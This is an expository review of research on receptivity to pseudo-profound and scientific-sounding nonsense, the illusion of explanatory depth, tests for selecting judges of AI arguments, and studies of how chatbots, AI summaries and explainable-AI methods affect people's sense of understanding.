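A pseudo-profound title raised a picture's rating by between 0.2 and 0.4 points, while a mundane title made no significant difference. The students were probably not just averaging their opinions of the picture and the title, because they rated the mundane titles at only 1.77 on their own, which should have lowered the ratings of the pictures that carried them. In the third experiment, students still rated computer-generated pictures with pseudo-profound titles at 2.34, well below the 2.76 they gave to the artists' untitled pictures.

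The same experiments show that a profundity rating depends on what else people are rating. When students rated the pseudo-profound titles without any pictures, the average was 2.80 in the first experiment, where all the titles were pseudo-profound, and 3.49 in the second, where half were mundane. The two experiments used different students, but the contrast with mundane titles like *Canvas 8* probably accounts for much of the difference. Average BSR scores are therefore hard to compare between studies that use different mixtures of items.

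In a fourth experiment, Turpin and colleagues had 200 students rate the profundity of sentences from real exhibition texts and essays on art, chosen for features such as spatial metaphors that are hard to picture. Students who found these sentences more profound also found the random sentences more profound, with a correlation of 0.69, but their ratings of the art sentences were almost unrelated to their ratings of motivational quotations. This suggests that readers respond similarly to the art sentences and the random ones. It does not show that the art sentences are meaningless, since people can respond similarly to a difficult sentence and a meaningless one.

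Turpin and colleagues suggest that impressive but empty language is an easy way to gain prestige wherever success depends on other people's impressions. It would do little for a sprinter, because anyone can measure a sprinter's time. Readers of scientific work can still be misled, even though science also has objective standards. In a 2012 experiment by Kimmo Eriksson, people with graduate degrees in fields such as education and the humanities rated research summaries more highly when they contained a mathematical formula that made no sense in the context.

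The appearance of the text can also affect the ratings. In four studies, Tracy and colleagues presented empty passages in either an ordinary font or an ornate script that was hard to read, and overall people were less receptive to the passages in the script. The difficulty may have prompted people to think more carefully, or it may have removed the feeling of ease that makes a statement seem true. A simpler possibility is that people found the passages in the script less understandable but thought no differently of their content. This would still lower the overall score, because the researchers averaged ratings of how profound, believable, understandable and meaningful each passage was.

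In PsyPost's *Explanatory reflection reduces pseudo-profound bullshit receptivity, study finds*, the researcher Shane Littrell reports that critical reflection did little to reduce the appeal of fake news and empty scientific-sounding statements when they seemed to come from experts. Even after reflection, people sometimes found them nearly as convincing as true statements from an anonymous source. This may be partly because readers who lack the expertise to check a scientific claim have little to judge it by except its source.

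## Which people are more easily misled

Pseudo-profound statements impress some people but not others. A simple test that predicted who would be impressed might also help in choosing people to judge AI arguments. Psychologists have looked mostly for predictors of BSR scores, but also for predictors of the illusion of explanatory depth.

Researchers usually report the results as correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A positive correlation means people who score high on one measure tend to score high on the other, and a negative one means they tend to score low on it. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other. For example, a correlation of −0.33 corresponds to about 11%, which leaves about 89% of the variation unexplained.

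### Reasoning, vocabulary and belief

The Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) consists of short problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the price that comes to mind is 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The arithmetic is easy, so psychologists use the test to measure the habit of checking one's first thought.

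In the first study by Pennycook and colleagues, students with higher CRT scores rated the pseudo-profound statements lower, with a correlation of −0.33. A vocabulary test predicted the ratings slightly better, at −0.37. In this test, students picked the word closest in meaning to another, such as "secluded" for "cloistered". The researchers suggest that people who know word meanings more exactly may notice when the words in a sentence don't fit together. For example, someone who knows that to impart is to pass something on may wonder how good health could impart reality to creativity.

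| Correlation with BSR score | Study 1 (279 people) | Study 2 (187) | Study 3 (114) | Study 4 (232) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | −0.37 | −0.30 | – | – |
| CRT | −0.33 | – | – | – |
| Other problems with tempting wrong answers | −0.28 | −0.34 | −0.33 | −0.21 |
| Abstract puzzles (fluid intelligence) | – | −0.27 | – | – |
| Numeracy | −0.13 | −0.25 | – | – |
| Enjoyment of hard thinking | – | −0.13 (not significant) | – | – |
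| Faith in intuition | – | 0.30 | – | – |
| Ontological confusions | 0.31 | 0.45 | – | – |
| Religious belief | 0.27 | 0.27 | – | – |
| Paranormal belief | – | 0.35 | – | 0.30 |
| Belief in conspiracy theories | – | – | – | 0.17 |
| Belief in alternative medicine | – | – | – | 0.24 |

Numeracy may have predicted so little in the first study because the test had only three questions. A nine-question version in the second study was more reliable and gave a stronger result.

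Ontological confusions are mistakes about what kind of thing something is, such as treating a thought as a physical object or a lifeless thing as alive. Participants rated how literally true statements such as "A rock lives for a long time" were, and higher ratings meant higher scores for ontological confusion. Someone prone to these confusions may see nothing odd in "Imagination is inside exponential space time events", which gives imagination a location.

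Religious people and believers in the paranormal also found the statements more profound. The statements use vocabulary from spiritual writing, so some of these people may simply have liked the style.

People who said they trusted their intuition rated pseudo-profound statements higher, but those who said they enjoyed hard thinking did not rate them significantly lower. Evans, Sleegers and Mlakar (2020), in *Individual differences in receptivity to scientific bullshit*, found the same pattern among 543 Americans, where receptivity correlated at 0.39 with faith in intuition and at −0.04 with enjoyment of thinking. Asking people whether they enjoy hard thinking would therefore reveal little about their receptivity.

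In *Are Psychotic Experiences Related to Poorer Reflective Reasoning?*, Mækelæ, Moritz and Pfuhl (2018) tested students in Norway and found a non-significant correlation of −0.15 between CRT and BSR scores. But they had CRT scores for only 71 people, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.37 to 0.09, a range that includes the original result. Vocabulary (−0.27) and ontological confusions (0.33) predicted receptivity about as well as in the original study. Students who reported more psychotic-like experiences, such as feeling that electrical devices can influence their thoughts, also gave higher ratings (0.30).

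PsyPost's *People with lower cognitive ability more likely to fall for pseudo-profound bullshit* reports on a meta-analysis by Geraldy Sepúlveda-Páez and colleagues. Across the published studies, people who were more receptive to pseudo-profound statements did worse on tests of cognitive reflection, vocabulary and numeracy, and were more likely to hold religious, paranormal and conspiracy beliefs.

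### Better detectors or harsher critics

Reflective people may give empty sentences lower ratings because they recognise them as empty, or only because they rate every sentence more harshly. In the second case, they would also give lower ratings to meaningful quotations, so their bullshit sensitivity (the gap between their ratings of the two kinds of sentence) would be no greater than other people's.

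Two later studies allow this comparison outside the original studies. *Bullshit-sensitivity predicts prosocial behavior* (Erlandsson, Nilsson and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 1,015 Swedish adults from a roughly representative panel. *Culture as a Moderator of Epistemically Suspect Beliefs* (Majima, Walker and colleagues, 2022) compared 200 Americans with 201 Japanese participants. Both used the CRT, while Pennycook and colleagues used similar problems. The sensitivity figures below for the United States and Japan are calculated from the averages, spreads and correlations that Majima and colleagues report.

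| Correlation of reasoning score with: | Ratings of pseudo-profound statements | Ratings of quotations | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennycook and colleagues, Study 3 | −0.33 | −0.12 | 0.23 |
| Pennycook and colleagues, Study 4 | −0.21 | −0.14 | 0.10 |
| Majima and colleagues, United States | −0.38 | −0.18 | 0.29 |
| Majima and colleagues, Japan | −0.05 | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| Erlandsson and colleagues, Sweden | −0.35 | 0.16 | 0.42 |

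The original evidence that reflective people are better at detecting empty statements was weak, because reflectiveness did not correlate significantly with sensitivity in the larger Study 4. Good reasoners in that study were less impressed by the quotations as well as by the empty statements.

Pennycook and colleagues note that some participants knew of Deepak Chopra. Familiarity with his style could have helped some of them spot the imitations, while his admirers might have rated the imitations more generously. Without these participants, the correlation rose to 0.31 in Study 3 and 0.19 in Study 4, both significant. The Study 4 correlation still corresponds to less than 4% of the variation in sensitivity.

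The Swedish result is much stronger. Participants rated how meaningful seven empty sentences and seven real quotations were on a scale from 1 to 6. The empty sentences averaged about 2.6 and the quotations about 4.3. People with higher CRT scores rated the empty sentences lower and the quotations higher. They seem to have been better at telling the two apart, since people who were just harsher raters would have rated both lower.

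But carelessness could produce the same pattern. Someone who clicks at random will average about 3.5 for both kinds of sentence, which is too high for the empty ones and too low for the quotations. The same person will probably fail the CRT. Time spent on the survey did correlate with both CRT scores (0.33) and sensitivity (0.40). Holding time constant reduces the correlation between CRT scores and sensitivity from 0.42 to about 0.33. Carelessness therefore seems to explain some, but not most, of the result, although time is only a rough measure of care.

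In Japan, reflective people were no better at telling the sentences apart. Average ratings of the pseudo-profound statements were almost identical in the two countries, 2.60 in the United States and 2.58 in Japan, but CRT scores predicted the ratings only in the United States. Majima and colleagues speculate that the CRT may partly measure willingness to go against cultural norms, and that paranormal beliefs may violate those norms less in Japan than in the West. The Japanese participants also read the sentences in translation, which may have changed how they sounded.

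Seeing objects that weren't there was the one predictor that did work in both countries. Participants looked at 24 grainy pictures, half with a hard-to-see object and half with only visual noise. People who more often reported objects in the noise also found the pseudo-profound statements more profound (0.33 in the United States and 0.25 in Japan). They also found more of the objects that were there, which suggests that they needed less evidence to say they had seen something, and perhaps also to say that a sentence was deep.

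### Politics and charity

*Misperceiving Bullshit as Profound Is Associated with Favorable Views of Cruz, Rubio, Trump and Conservatism* (Pfattheicher and Schindler, 2016) reports a study of 196 Americans who took the BSR and rated six presidential candidates during the 2016 primaries. People with favourable views of the three Republicans found the statements more profound, as did people who called themselves conservative. The link was strongest for Ted Cruz and weakest for Donald Trump. Favourable views of the three Democrats were not significantly related to BSR scores.

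Pfattheicher and Schindler also tested whether conservatives see depth in everything, and found that they did not rate a set of "mundane" statements significantly higher. Their example of a mundane statement, "A wet person does not fear the rain", is one of the motivational quotations from the original studies. The average rating of 3.16 is also typical of the quotations, whereas mundane statements had averaged 1.44. If the control statements were quotations, the result would mean that conservatives were more impressed by empty sentences but not significantly more impressed by meaningful ones.

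Later work supports a link with social conservatism in particular. Evans and colleagues report that *Are neoliberals more susceptible to bullshit?* had already found that American conservatives were more receptive. In their own three studies, with 1,948 Americans in total, BSR scores had a correlation of 0.29 with social conservatism and 0.14 with economic conservatism. People who tend to agree with any survey question might score high on both conservatism and BSR, but correcting for this tendency made little difference.

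By contrast, the correlation was −0.01 in the Swedish survey, where people placed themselves on a left-right scale. Another Swedish study, which Evans and colleagues describe, linked receptivity to social rather than economic conservatism. A single left-right scale combines the two and could hide such a link. Religion may also explain part of the link between conservatism and receptivity, since religious people are more receptive, and Pfattheicher and Schindler did not measure religiosity. Even the correlation of 0.29 corresponds to only 8% of the variation, so a person's politics is a poor predictor of their receptivity.

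Near the end of their survey, Erlandsson and colleagues let participants either go straight to the final questions or answer some extra ones to earn five kronor (about 60 cents) for a charity. The 58% who chose the extra questions tended to have greater sensitivity (a correlation of 0.36), as did people who had given money to charity in the past year (0.20). These results mostly held after the researchers controlled for reasoning ability, time spent, age, education and religiosity. Still, a patient participant is more likely both to read each sentence carefully and to agree to more questions, so the larger correlation may reflect patience more than generosity.

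### Scientific and corporate nonsense

Someone who judges AI arguments will meet technical language more often than sentences about wholeness. Evans and colleagues wrote scientific nonsense by taking physical laws and replacing their main words with random terms from a physics glossary. One sentence refers to "the total magnetic sublimation through a stiff photon". Participants rated how truthful the sentences were, from 1 to 5.

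People who were more receptive to the scientific nonsense also tended to be more receptive to the pseudo-profound statements, with a correlation of 0.60 between the two sets of ratings. A fondness for spiritual language can't explain this, since the scientific sentences contain none. Each set of ratings still leaves nearly two-thirds of the variation in the other unexplained.

About 900 of the participants also rated real physical laws, such as a formulation of the second law of thermodynamics. They gave the real laws an average rating of 3.01 and the nonsense 2.75, so they could barely tell the two apart. People who believed more of the nonsense also believed more of the real laws (a correlation of 0.62). Participants differed mainly in how readily they believed anything that sounded scientific.

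People with a strong belief in the value of science were slightly more likely to accept the nonsense (0.12). Scores on a test of scientific knowledge made no significant difference among the 1,040 people who took it. However, its seven true-or-false questions were easy, such as whether the centre of the earth is very hot. Knowing such facts would not help anyone recognise a false law about photons, so the result is weak evidence of how a physicist would do.

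Corporate language is another source of empty sentences. Littrell (2026), in *The Corporate Bullshit Receptivity Scale*, tested how people respond to it in four studies. The participants were 1,018 working adults in the United States and Canada, according to Kara-Yakoubian (2026) in *New study finds link between receptivity to “corporate bullshit” and weaker leadership skills*. They rated how much "business savvy" they saw in real quotations from business leaders and in sentences an algorithm had assembled from buzzwords.

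People who saw more business savvy in the empty sentences did worse on the CRT and on tests of fluid intelligence. They were also more likely to find mission statements inspiring and to see their own supervisors as charismatic. They made worse decisions in exercises that described a workplace problem and asked what to do, and receptivity predicted the quality of these decisions better than any other measure did.

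People who were more easily impressed by pseudo-profound statements also more often admitted to using exaggerated or misleading language to impress others. People who use such language do not seem to be better at seeing through it. The correlation does not show which comes first, and some people may repeat the jargon because they sincerely admire it.

Littrell warns against using any one scale for every purpose. In an example that Kara-Yakoubian quotes, a business professional may laugh at talk of "vibrational energies" and then accept empty claims about a "customer differentiated value proposition" at work. This fits the correlation of 0.60 between receptivity to spiritual and scientific nonsense, which is low enough for people to resist one and believe the other. A judge who scores well on the BSR may still believe nonsense written in the language of their own profession.

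### Who overrates their own explanations

Fewer studies have looked for predictors of the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* cites work by Philip Fernbach and colleagues in which people with high CRT scores showed a smaller illusion about commercial products. In the paper's own experiment, Christian Gaviria and Javier Corredor found the same for history. They had 255 students rate their understanding of eight events in Colombian history, such as the founding of the FARC guerrilla movement. Each student then explained one event and rated their understanding of it again.

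The average rating fell by about one point on the 7-point scale. The drop was about a third of a point smaller for each of the three CRT problems that a student had solved. In standardised terms, this relationship was −0.23, somewhat weaker than the one between CRT and BSR scores.

The experiment mainly tested whether distraction makes the illusion larger. While giving their first ratings, about half the students had to remember a pattern of squares and two nonsense syllables, and they had only four seconds to answer. If people avoid the illusion by thinking carefully, these students should have overrated themselves more. Their ratings later fell by about a third of a point more than the others', but this difference was not quite significant. The comparison was also weak, because the other students had to remember a pattern too, though an easier one.

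Students who did better on the memory tasks showed a smaller illusion in both groups, with correlations of −0.23 and −0.26. Gaviria and Corredor conclude that distraction may enlarge the illusion in people whose memory it strains. They found this in exploratory analyses after their main predictions had failed, so it needs a separate test.

Reflective students may have judged themselves more accurately at the start, but they may also have known more history or lost less confidence after a poor explanation.

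Expertise can reduce or increase the illusion. Students who had taken university courses on Colombian history showed an illusion about half a point smaller. But the graduates Fisher and Keil tested in 2016 overrated themselves only on topics from their own fields, such as the laws of thermodynamics.

Forgetting might explain why the two results differ. Some of the Colombian students were still taking the courses, whereas graduates may remember that they once understood thermodynamics without noticing how much they have since forgotten. People may also base their ratings partly on what they think they ought to know. *Understanding, fast and shallow* cites a study in which people overestimated their knowledge of a topic after hearing that it belonged to their area of expertise. A physics degree gives its holder a similar reason for confidence, even if they can no longer explain the physics.

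The evidence for this second explanation is mixed. In earlier experiments by Gaviria and Corredor, people overrated their understanding of historical events more when they thought it socially desirable to understand them. The experiment with 255 students did not replicate this result, perhaps because the events differed too little in how desirable they were to understand.

Knowledge that people still use seems to protect them. Experienced cyclists made few errors when they drew bicycles for Rebecca Lawson's study, and irrelevant talk of brain areas did not persuade the experts in Deena Weisberg's experiments. People who judge AI arguments are most at risk with subjects they studied long ago. They may still know enough to follow the terms and find the subject familiar, but not enough to notice a missing step.

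### Whether the same people have both tendencies

People who score low on the Cognitive Reflection Test tend to be more receptive to pseudo-profound statements and to show a larger illusion of explanatory depth, so we might expect both tendencies in the same people. Nobody seems to have tested this by giving one group both the Bullshit Receptivity scale and the re-rating procedure.

If the illusion of explanatory depth and receptivity to pseudo-profound statements were connected only through the habits that the CRT measures, their correlation should be about 0.08 (0.33 × 0.23). A study would need well over a thousand people to have a good chance of detecting a correlation that small. A much larger correlation would mean that the two have something else in common, perhaps a general habit of trusting the feeling of having understood.

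The closest evidence is PsyPost's *Bullshit receptivity associated with poorer metacognitive accuracy and illusory feelings of success* (2023), which links receptivity to less accurate judgments of one's own thinking and a false sense of success. This is closer to the overconfidence that calibration studies measure than to the illusion of explanatory depth.

Explaining may reduce both the illusion of explanatory depth and receptivity to pseudo-profound statements. Trying to explain how a zipper works can show people that they understand it less well than they thought. Similarly, in three studies that PsyPost describes, people became less receptive to pseudo-profound statements when they thought critically about their reasons for a belief and how to explain them to others. This did not help with scientific nonsense, perhaps because readers who can't explain a sentence about photons blame their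 own ignorance of physics.

### Choosing judges by their test scores

If an organisation gave the CRT to a large pool of people and kept the higher-scoring half as judges, the judges would average about 0.80 standard deviations above the pool on the CRT, assuming scores follow a bell curve. With a correlation of −0.33 between CRT scores and receptivity, their average receptivity would be only about 0.26 standard deviations below the pool's (0.80 × 0.33). BSR scores have a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, so if the pool averaged 2.6, the judges would average about 2.4. If the organisation kept only the top tenth, their average would still be about 2.1, just above "somewhat profound".

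The same calculation applies to other correlations. The last column of the table gives the chance that, of two people picked at random, the one with the better test score is also better on the trait that matters. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Size of the correlation | Where it comes from | Share of variation | Gain from keeping the better half, in standard deviations | Chance of picking the better of two people |
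|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Reasoning and sensitivity, Pennycook and colleagues, Study 4 | 1% | 0.08 | 53% |
| 0.23 | Reasoning and sensitivity, Pennycook and colleagues, Study 3 | 5% | 0.18 | 57% |
| 0.33 | CRT and receptivity, Pennycook and colleagues, Study 1 | 11% | 0.26 | 61% |
| 0.42 | CRT and sensitivity, Erlandsson and colleagues | 18% | 0.34 | 64% |

Sensitivity matters more than receptivity here, because a judge who rejects every statement has low receptivity but is of no use. Selecting judges by reasoning score improves sensitivity by between 0.08 and 0.34 standard deviations, depending on the study, but would not have improved it in the Japanese sample.

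Combining tests improves prediction a little. In the first study, CRT scores and vocabulary together account for about 18% of the variation in receptivity, compared with 11% for the CRT alone. The gain from keeping the better-scoring half rises from 0.26 to about 0.33 standard deviations. The gain would be smaller in a pool of people who all reason well, because their scores would differ less.

These figures concern ratings of empty sentences, but a judge has to evaluate arguments, and nobody knows how closely the two skills are related. If receptivity to pseudo-profound statements predicted acceptance of bad arguments as well as it predicts acceptance of scientific nonsense, at 0.60, and the CRT had no other connection with judging arguments, the correlation between CRT scores and rejecting bad arguments would be only about 0.20. Keeping the half of the judges with the higher CRT scores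 would then lower the average acceptance of bad arguments by only 0.16 standard deviations.

A gain of this size may still be worth having, since the CRT takes only a few minutes. But someone with a high score can easily be a poor judge, and excluding everyone with a low score would lose many good judges. Tests that resemble the work should do better. In Littrell's studies, people's responses to empty business language best predicted workplace decisions, though he does not consider his scale ready for use in hiring. The closest equivalent for AI arguments would be to have candidates judge arguments that experts already know to be sound or unsound.

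## What AI explanations do to people's sense of understanding

People who judge an AI system's argument can usually ask the system to explain it. The explanation may help them judge, or it may only make them feel that they understand. Before chatbots became common, psychologists studied a simpler version of this problem in people who looked up explanations with a search engine.

### From search engines to chatbots

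In a series of nine experiments reported in 2015, Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil found that people who had searched the internet for explanations felt better able to explain other things, even ones unrelated to what they had looked up. For instance, someone who has just read online how a zipper works might feel more able to explain how tornadoes form. Fisher thinks people count information they can find online as their own knowledge. Sloman and Rabb similarly found that people feel they understand a glowing rock better when scientists understand it and share what they know.

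Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, compared people who searched for explanations with people who read the same explanations without searching. The searchers rated their ability to explain things higher, so something about the search itself seems to raise confidence.

A chatbot does most of the searching for its users and gives them a finished explanation. This could weaken the effect, because they have done less themselves, or strengthen it, because the answer comes so easily. In *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, Aslanov and Felmer (2025) tested 102 university students on four general-knowledge questions, such as how zippers work, and prepared an explanation for each in advance. One group put the questions to a customised version of ChatGPT, which returned the prepared texts. A second group read the same texts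 on a screen without knowing where they came from, and a third group received no texts. The students then predicted how good an explanation they could give, wrote it, and rated it, using a 7-point scale both times.

The second ratings were lower than the predictions, and the gap was largest in the chatbot group, where it was about half a point larger than among the students who read the same texts directly and 0.9 points larger than among those who had no texts. *Overconfidence without Understanding*, a preprint about the experiment, reports that the chatbot users wrote less accurate explanations than the students who read the texts.

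The group whose ratings fell most had also written worse explanations than the direct readers, so they were probably reacting to a real shortcoming, not just losing confidence. But the chatbot may not have raised their confidence. They may have made the same predictions as the direct readers and then explained the texts less well, perhaps because they had read them less carefully.

The chatbot users also knew that the text came from ChatGPT, and the direct readers didn't, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of using a chatbot from the effect of knowing this. Each group had only about 34 students, so the difference between them needs to be replicated.

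Student research from 2026 appears to show the opposite. Some people used ChatGPT to find the answers to a set of questions, while others thought about the questions without help. Everyone then rated how well they could answer new, unrelated questions. The ChatGPT users were less confident than the others in one study of 223 college students and another of 290 online participants.

These results need not conflict, because one concerns questions the chatbot had just answered and the other new ones. A student who has just read about zippers may have the illusion of knowing, but has no text to remember when asked a new question. Someone who has just relied on ChatGPT for several answers may also notice how much they needed it, or compare its polished answers with what they could write themselves.

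The student research is harder to reconcile with the experiments by Fisher, Goddu and Keil, in which people also rated unrelated questions but became more confident after searching. Perhaps people who search take some credit for the answer because they chose the search terms and the page, whereas chatbot users can see that they did not produce the answer. Researchers could test this by having some people search, others use a chatbot and others do neither, then asking them all to rate the same new questions.

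### AI summaries and web search

*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), by Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun, compares what people learn from AI systems and from search engines in seven experiments with 10,462 people. In most of the experiments, people learned about a topic, such as how to grow a vegetable garden, either from an AI system like ChatGPT or from ordinary Google results. They could take as long as they liked, then wrote advice on the topic for a friend.

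*Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (Melumad, 2025) reports that the people who learned from AI put less effort into their advice, which was shorter and more generic and contained fewer facts. Other people then read the advice without knowing how its writers had learned about the topic. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports that these 1,501 readers found the advice from AI users less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

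Melumad and Yun tested whether the AI users wrote thinner advice because they had seen a narrower range of information. In one experiment, the chatbot and the search results contained the same facts, and the AI users still learned less. The same happened when everyone used Google, but some people saw its AI-generated summary and others saw the standard results. Melumad attributes the difference to the work of searching the web, where people have to choose pages, interpret them and combine what they find. Adding web links to the chatbot's answers did not help, because people who already had a summary saw little reason to open them.

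The AI users also felt that they had learned less, and their advice suggests they were right. By contrast, the physics students in the study by Deslauriers and colleagues felt they had learned more from lectures when they had learned less. Both lectures and AI summaries spare people some effort, so ease alone does not determine how much people feel they have learned. Perhaps someone who has read a single summary can easily see that there is more to know about growing vegetables, whereas a good lecture may not remind a student how much is left to learn.

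Advice is only a rough measure of what a person knows, because someone may know about compost and leave it out to finish sooner. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* points out that participants received the same payment however good their advice was, and that people with a personal stake in the result might behave differently. Follow-up questions, such as what to do when the leaves turn yellow, would have shown more clearly whether the AI users knew less or just wrote less.

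### Judging one's own work with AI

People may also misjudge the work they do with an AI system's help. Daniela Fernandes, Robin Welsch and colleagues investigated this in two experiments using logical reasoning questions from the American Law School Admission Test (LSAT). *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) describes the experiments, which appeared in the journal *Computers in Human Behavior*.

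In the first study, 246 Americans answered 20 questions and had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each. They got about 13 right on average, roughly three more than people who had taken the same test earlier without AI, but they thought they had got about 17 right. They also tended to be confident in both their right and wrong answers. ChatGPT scored higher on its own than people did with its help, partly because they sometimes overrode its correct answers.

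The second experiment had 452 participants, some of whom worked without AI. The researchers offered a bonus to anyone who estimated their score correctly, in case people in the first experiment had not tried hard enough. Participants with AI help again scored higher than those without it, and again overestimated their scores.

The participants may have overestimated ChatGPT more than they overestimated their own understanding. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* says that most of them rarely sent more than one message per question, and often pasted in the question and accepted the answer. Someone who works this way and predicts a score of 17 is largely estimating how often ChatGPT is right. Dolan mentions the illusion of explanatory depth as one possible cause. But score estimates cannot show whether people thought they could explain the answers, because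 someone may trust an answer while knowing they don't understand it.

Participants with higher AI literacy, meaning knowledge of AI and how to use it, were more confident but judged their performance less accurately. This does not show that learning about AI makes people worse at judging their own performance. Aalto University describes these participants as people who considered themselves AI literate, and people who tend to overrate their abilities would probably overestimate both their knowledge of AI and their test scores. Testing their knowledge of AI could separate real knowledge from overconfidence.

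Among people who worked alone, the lowest scorers overestimated themselves the most, the usual Dunning–Kruger pattern. With AI help, high and low scorers overestimated themselves by similar amounts. An organisation that chose the best scorers in the AI group would therefore not have found people much better at judging their own results.

AI help does not always lead to overestimation. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports an experiment in which 704 people, divided into five groups, predicted their scores on a final six-question test. People without AI underestimated their scores by 0.93 questions on average, and those with AI alone by 0.53. The differences among the five groups were not significant.

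The experiment also measured whether people were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. On this measure, 0.5 means confidence doesn't predict whether an answer is right, and 1 means a person is always more confident in the right ones. The average was 0.75 without AI and 0.70 with AI alone, and this difference was not significant either. But *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration* found that when people made diagnostic decisions, those who worked without help matched their confidence to their accuracy best. The effect of AI help on how well people judge themselves therefore seems to depend on the task, and the four-point gap on the LSAT may not apply to other kinds of work.

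### Explaining the decisions of an AI system

People may also want to know how an AI system reaches its own decisions. For example, a lender that uses AI to assess loan requests might ask why the system rated one applicant as risky. The calculations are usually too complicated to follow, so researchers in explainable AI have developed methods that produce simplified explanations. A common kind shows how much each fact about an applicant, such as their income or debts, raised or lowered the predicted risk. Researchers call this a local explanation because it covers only one prediction.

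Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion of explanatory depth among people who read AI explanations. Elsayed and Verheyen (2024), in *ChatGPT and the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, describe how participants took the role of lenders and saw 16 loan requests with an AI system's risk predictions. They then completed several tasks, including writing a detailed explanation of how the system made its predictions. Most rated their understanding lower afterwards.

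Local explanations can easily give people too much confidence, because they seem to reveal a general rule. Suppose a low income greatly increases the predicted risk for one applicant. A reader may conclude that the system always treats a low income this way, but it might matter much less for an applicant with no debts. Trying to write out the rule could make the reader notice that they don't know it. However, the evidence for this effect comes from people's ratings of their own understanding, and the later experiments with zippers and helicopters found that such ratings can also fall for other reasons.

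Elsayed and Verheyen tested whether students overrate their understanding of ChatGPT itself. In 2023, they asked 170 students who were not studying computer science to rate their understanding of how it works. The average rating was 4.17 on a 7-point scale. Some students then explained how ChatGPT works, and their ratings fell. The others read a university's warning against using ChatGPT's text in assignments, and their ratings rose.

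The warning mainly concerned fraud, unreliable sources and the risk of getting caught, so it could not have taught students much about how ChatGPT produces text. Reading about ChatGPT may have been enough to make them feel they understood it better. Elsayed and Verheyen did not test what the students knew, so they cannot rule out that some learned something from the warning. Neither the explanation task nor the warning changed how willing students were to submit text from ChatGPT as their own. Similarly, most people in the political experiments kept their opinions after finding that they understood a policy less well than they had thought.

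### When people feel they understand an AI system

Many explanations of AI systems are charts, which people often misread. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) tested whether it helps to add a written explanation by a language model that can read images. The 128 participants looked at charts about decisions in seven scenarios, both with and without the added text.

The text raised participants' ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points and their trust in the AI system by 0.26 points, both on 5-point scales. Ratings rose in all seven scenarios, and rose most among people with the least experience of such charts. The more the text made people feel they understood, the more their trust tended to rise. People may trust a system because they feel they understand it, but the experiment could not establish the cause.

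The participants only rated their understanding, so it is unclear how much the text helped them understand the system. It may have helped a lot, since a clear description can correct a misreading of a chart. But the false physics video gave students as strong a sense of understanding as the correct one, so misleading text might have raised the ratings as well. Truss and colleagues could have checked this by giving some participants an equally fluent but wrong description.

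Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, varied how correct the explanations were, and both tested participants' understanding and asked them to rate it. The 200 participants saw line graphs that a simulated AI system had sorted into two classes. Part of each line was highlighted to show what the system had supposedly based its decision on. In one group the highlighting was exactly right, and in the others it overlapped with the correct part by 85%, 70% or 55%. The researchers had made up the data and the classification rule, so participants could not use what they already knew.

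Participants practised on 20 graphs and learned after each one how the system had classified it. They then predicted its decisions on 20 more without feedback, a test of simulatability. Participants whose highlighting was 70% or 55% correct predicted less accurately than those whose highlighting was fully correct. Predictions were no less accurate at 55% than at 70%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive.

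Less correct explanations mainly reduced how many people learned to predict the system's decisions, rather than making everyone slightly worse at it. Even with fully correct highlighting, only some people did much better than chance. Some people predicted well but described the wrong pattern when the researchers asked what the system had used. They may have noticed something that usually appeared alongside the real pattern, in which case they would make mistakes on graphs that had one without the other.

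People's ratings also correlated with how well they predicted the system's decisions, but only in the group with fully correct highlighting. If the result holds more generally, people's sense of understanding is a useful guide only when the explanation is correct, which users of real AI systems usually can't check. However, Baer and colleagues had not planned this as a main test. With about fifty people in each group, a correlation had to be about 0.28 or higher to be statistically significant, so they could have missed a weaker relationship in the other groups.

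### Explanations without content

An explanation can be true without being informative. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) compared empty and informative explanations of when to start claiming Social Security, the American public pension. People who claim later receive larger monthly payments but for fewer years, so the best age depends partly on how long they live. An empty explanation could be that 70 is the best age because it gives the highest total payout, which only repeats what "best" means here. An informative one could be that a person who will live to 95 should wait because they will receive the larger payments for many years.

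The researchers divided 189 Americans equally into three groups, which received empty explanations, informative ones or none. Participants first practised on ten imaginary cases. After each attempt they saw the best ages, along with an explanation if their group received one. They then worked through ten new cases without explanations and earned a larger bonus the closer they came to the best ages.

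People found the empty explanations as satisfying as the informative ones, but the informative ones led to better results on the test. The numbers in brackets in the table are the probabilities of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the kind of explanation had no effect.

| Comparison | Average error in years | Bonus earned |
|---|---|---|
| Informative and empty explanations | Smaller with informative (0.003) | Larger with informative (0.008) |
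| Informative explanations and none | No significant difference (0.07) | Larger with informative (0.04) |
| Empty explanations and none | No significant difference (0.47) | No significant difference (0.85) |

The informative explanations therefore improved understanding that people could apply to new cases. The evidence is clearest in comparison with empty explanations. Compared with no explanation, the informative ones significantly increased the bonus but did not significantly reduce the average error, perhaps partly because everyone saw the best ages during practice and could learn something from their mistakes without any explanation. People's group assignment accounted for only about 6% of the variation in errors.

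The satisfaction ratings would not have helped anyone choose between the two kinds of explanation. Similarly, in Deena Weisberg's experiments, irrelevant statements about the brain made circular explanations more satisfying. But some people may have rated the empty explanations well only because they appreciated the attempt to help.

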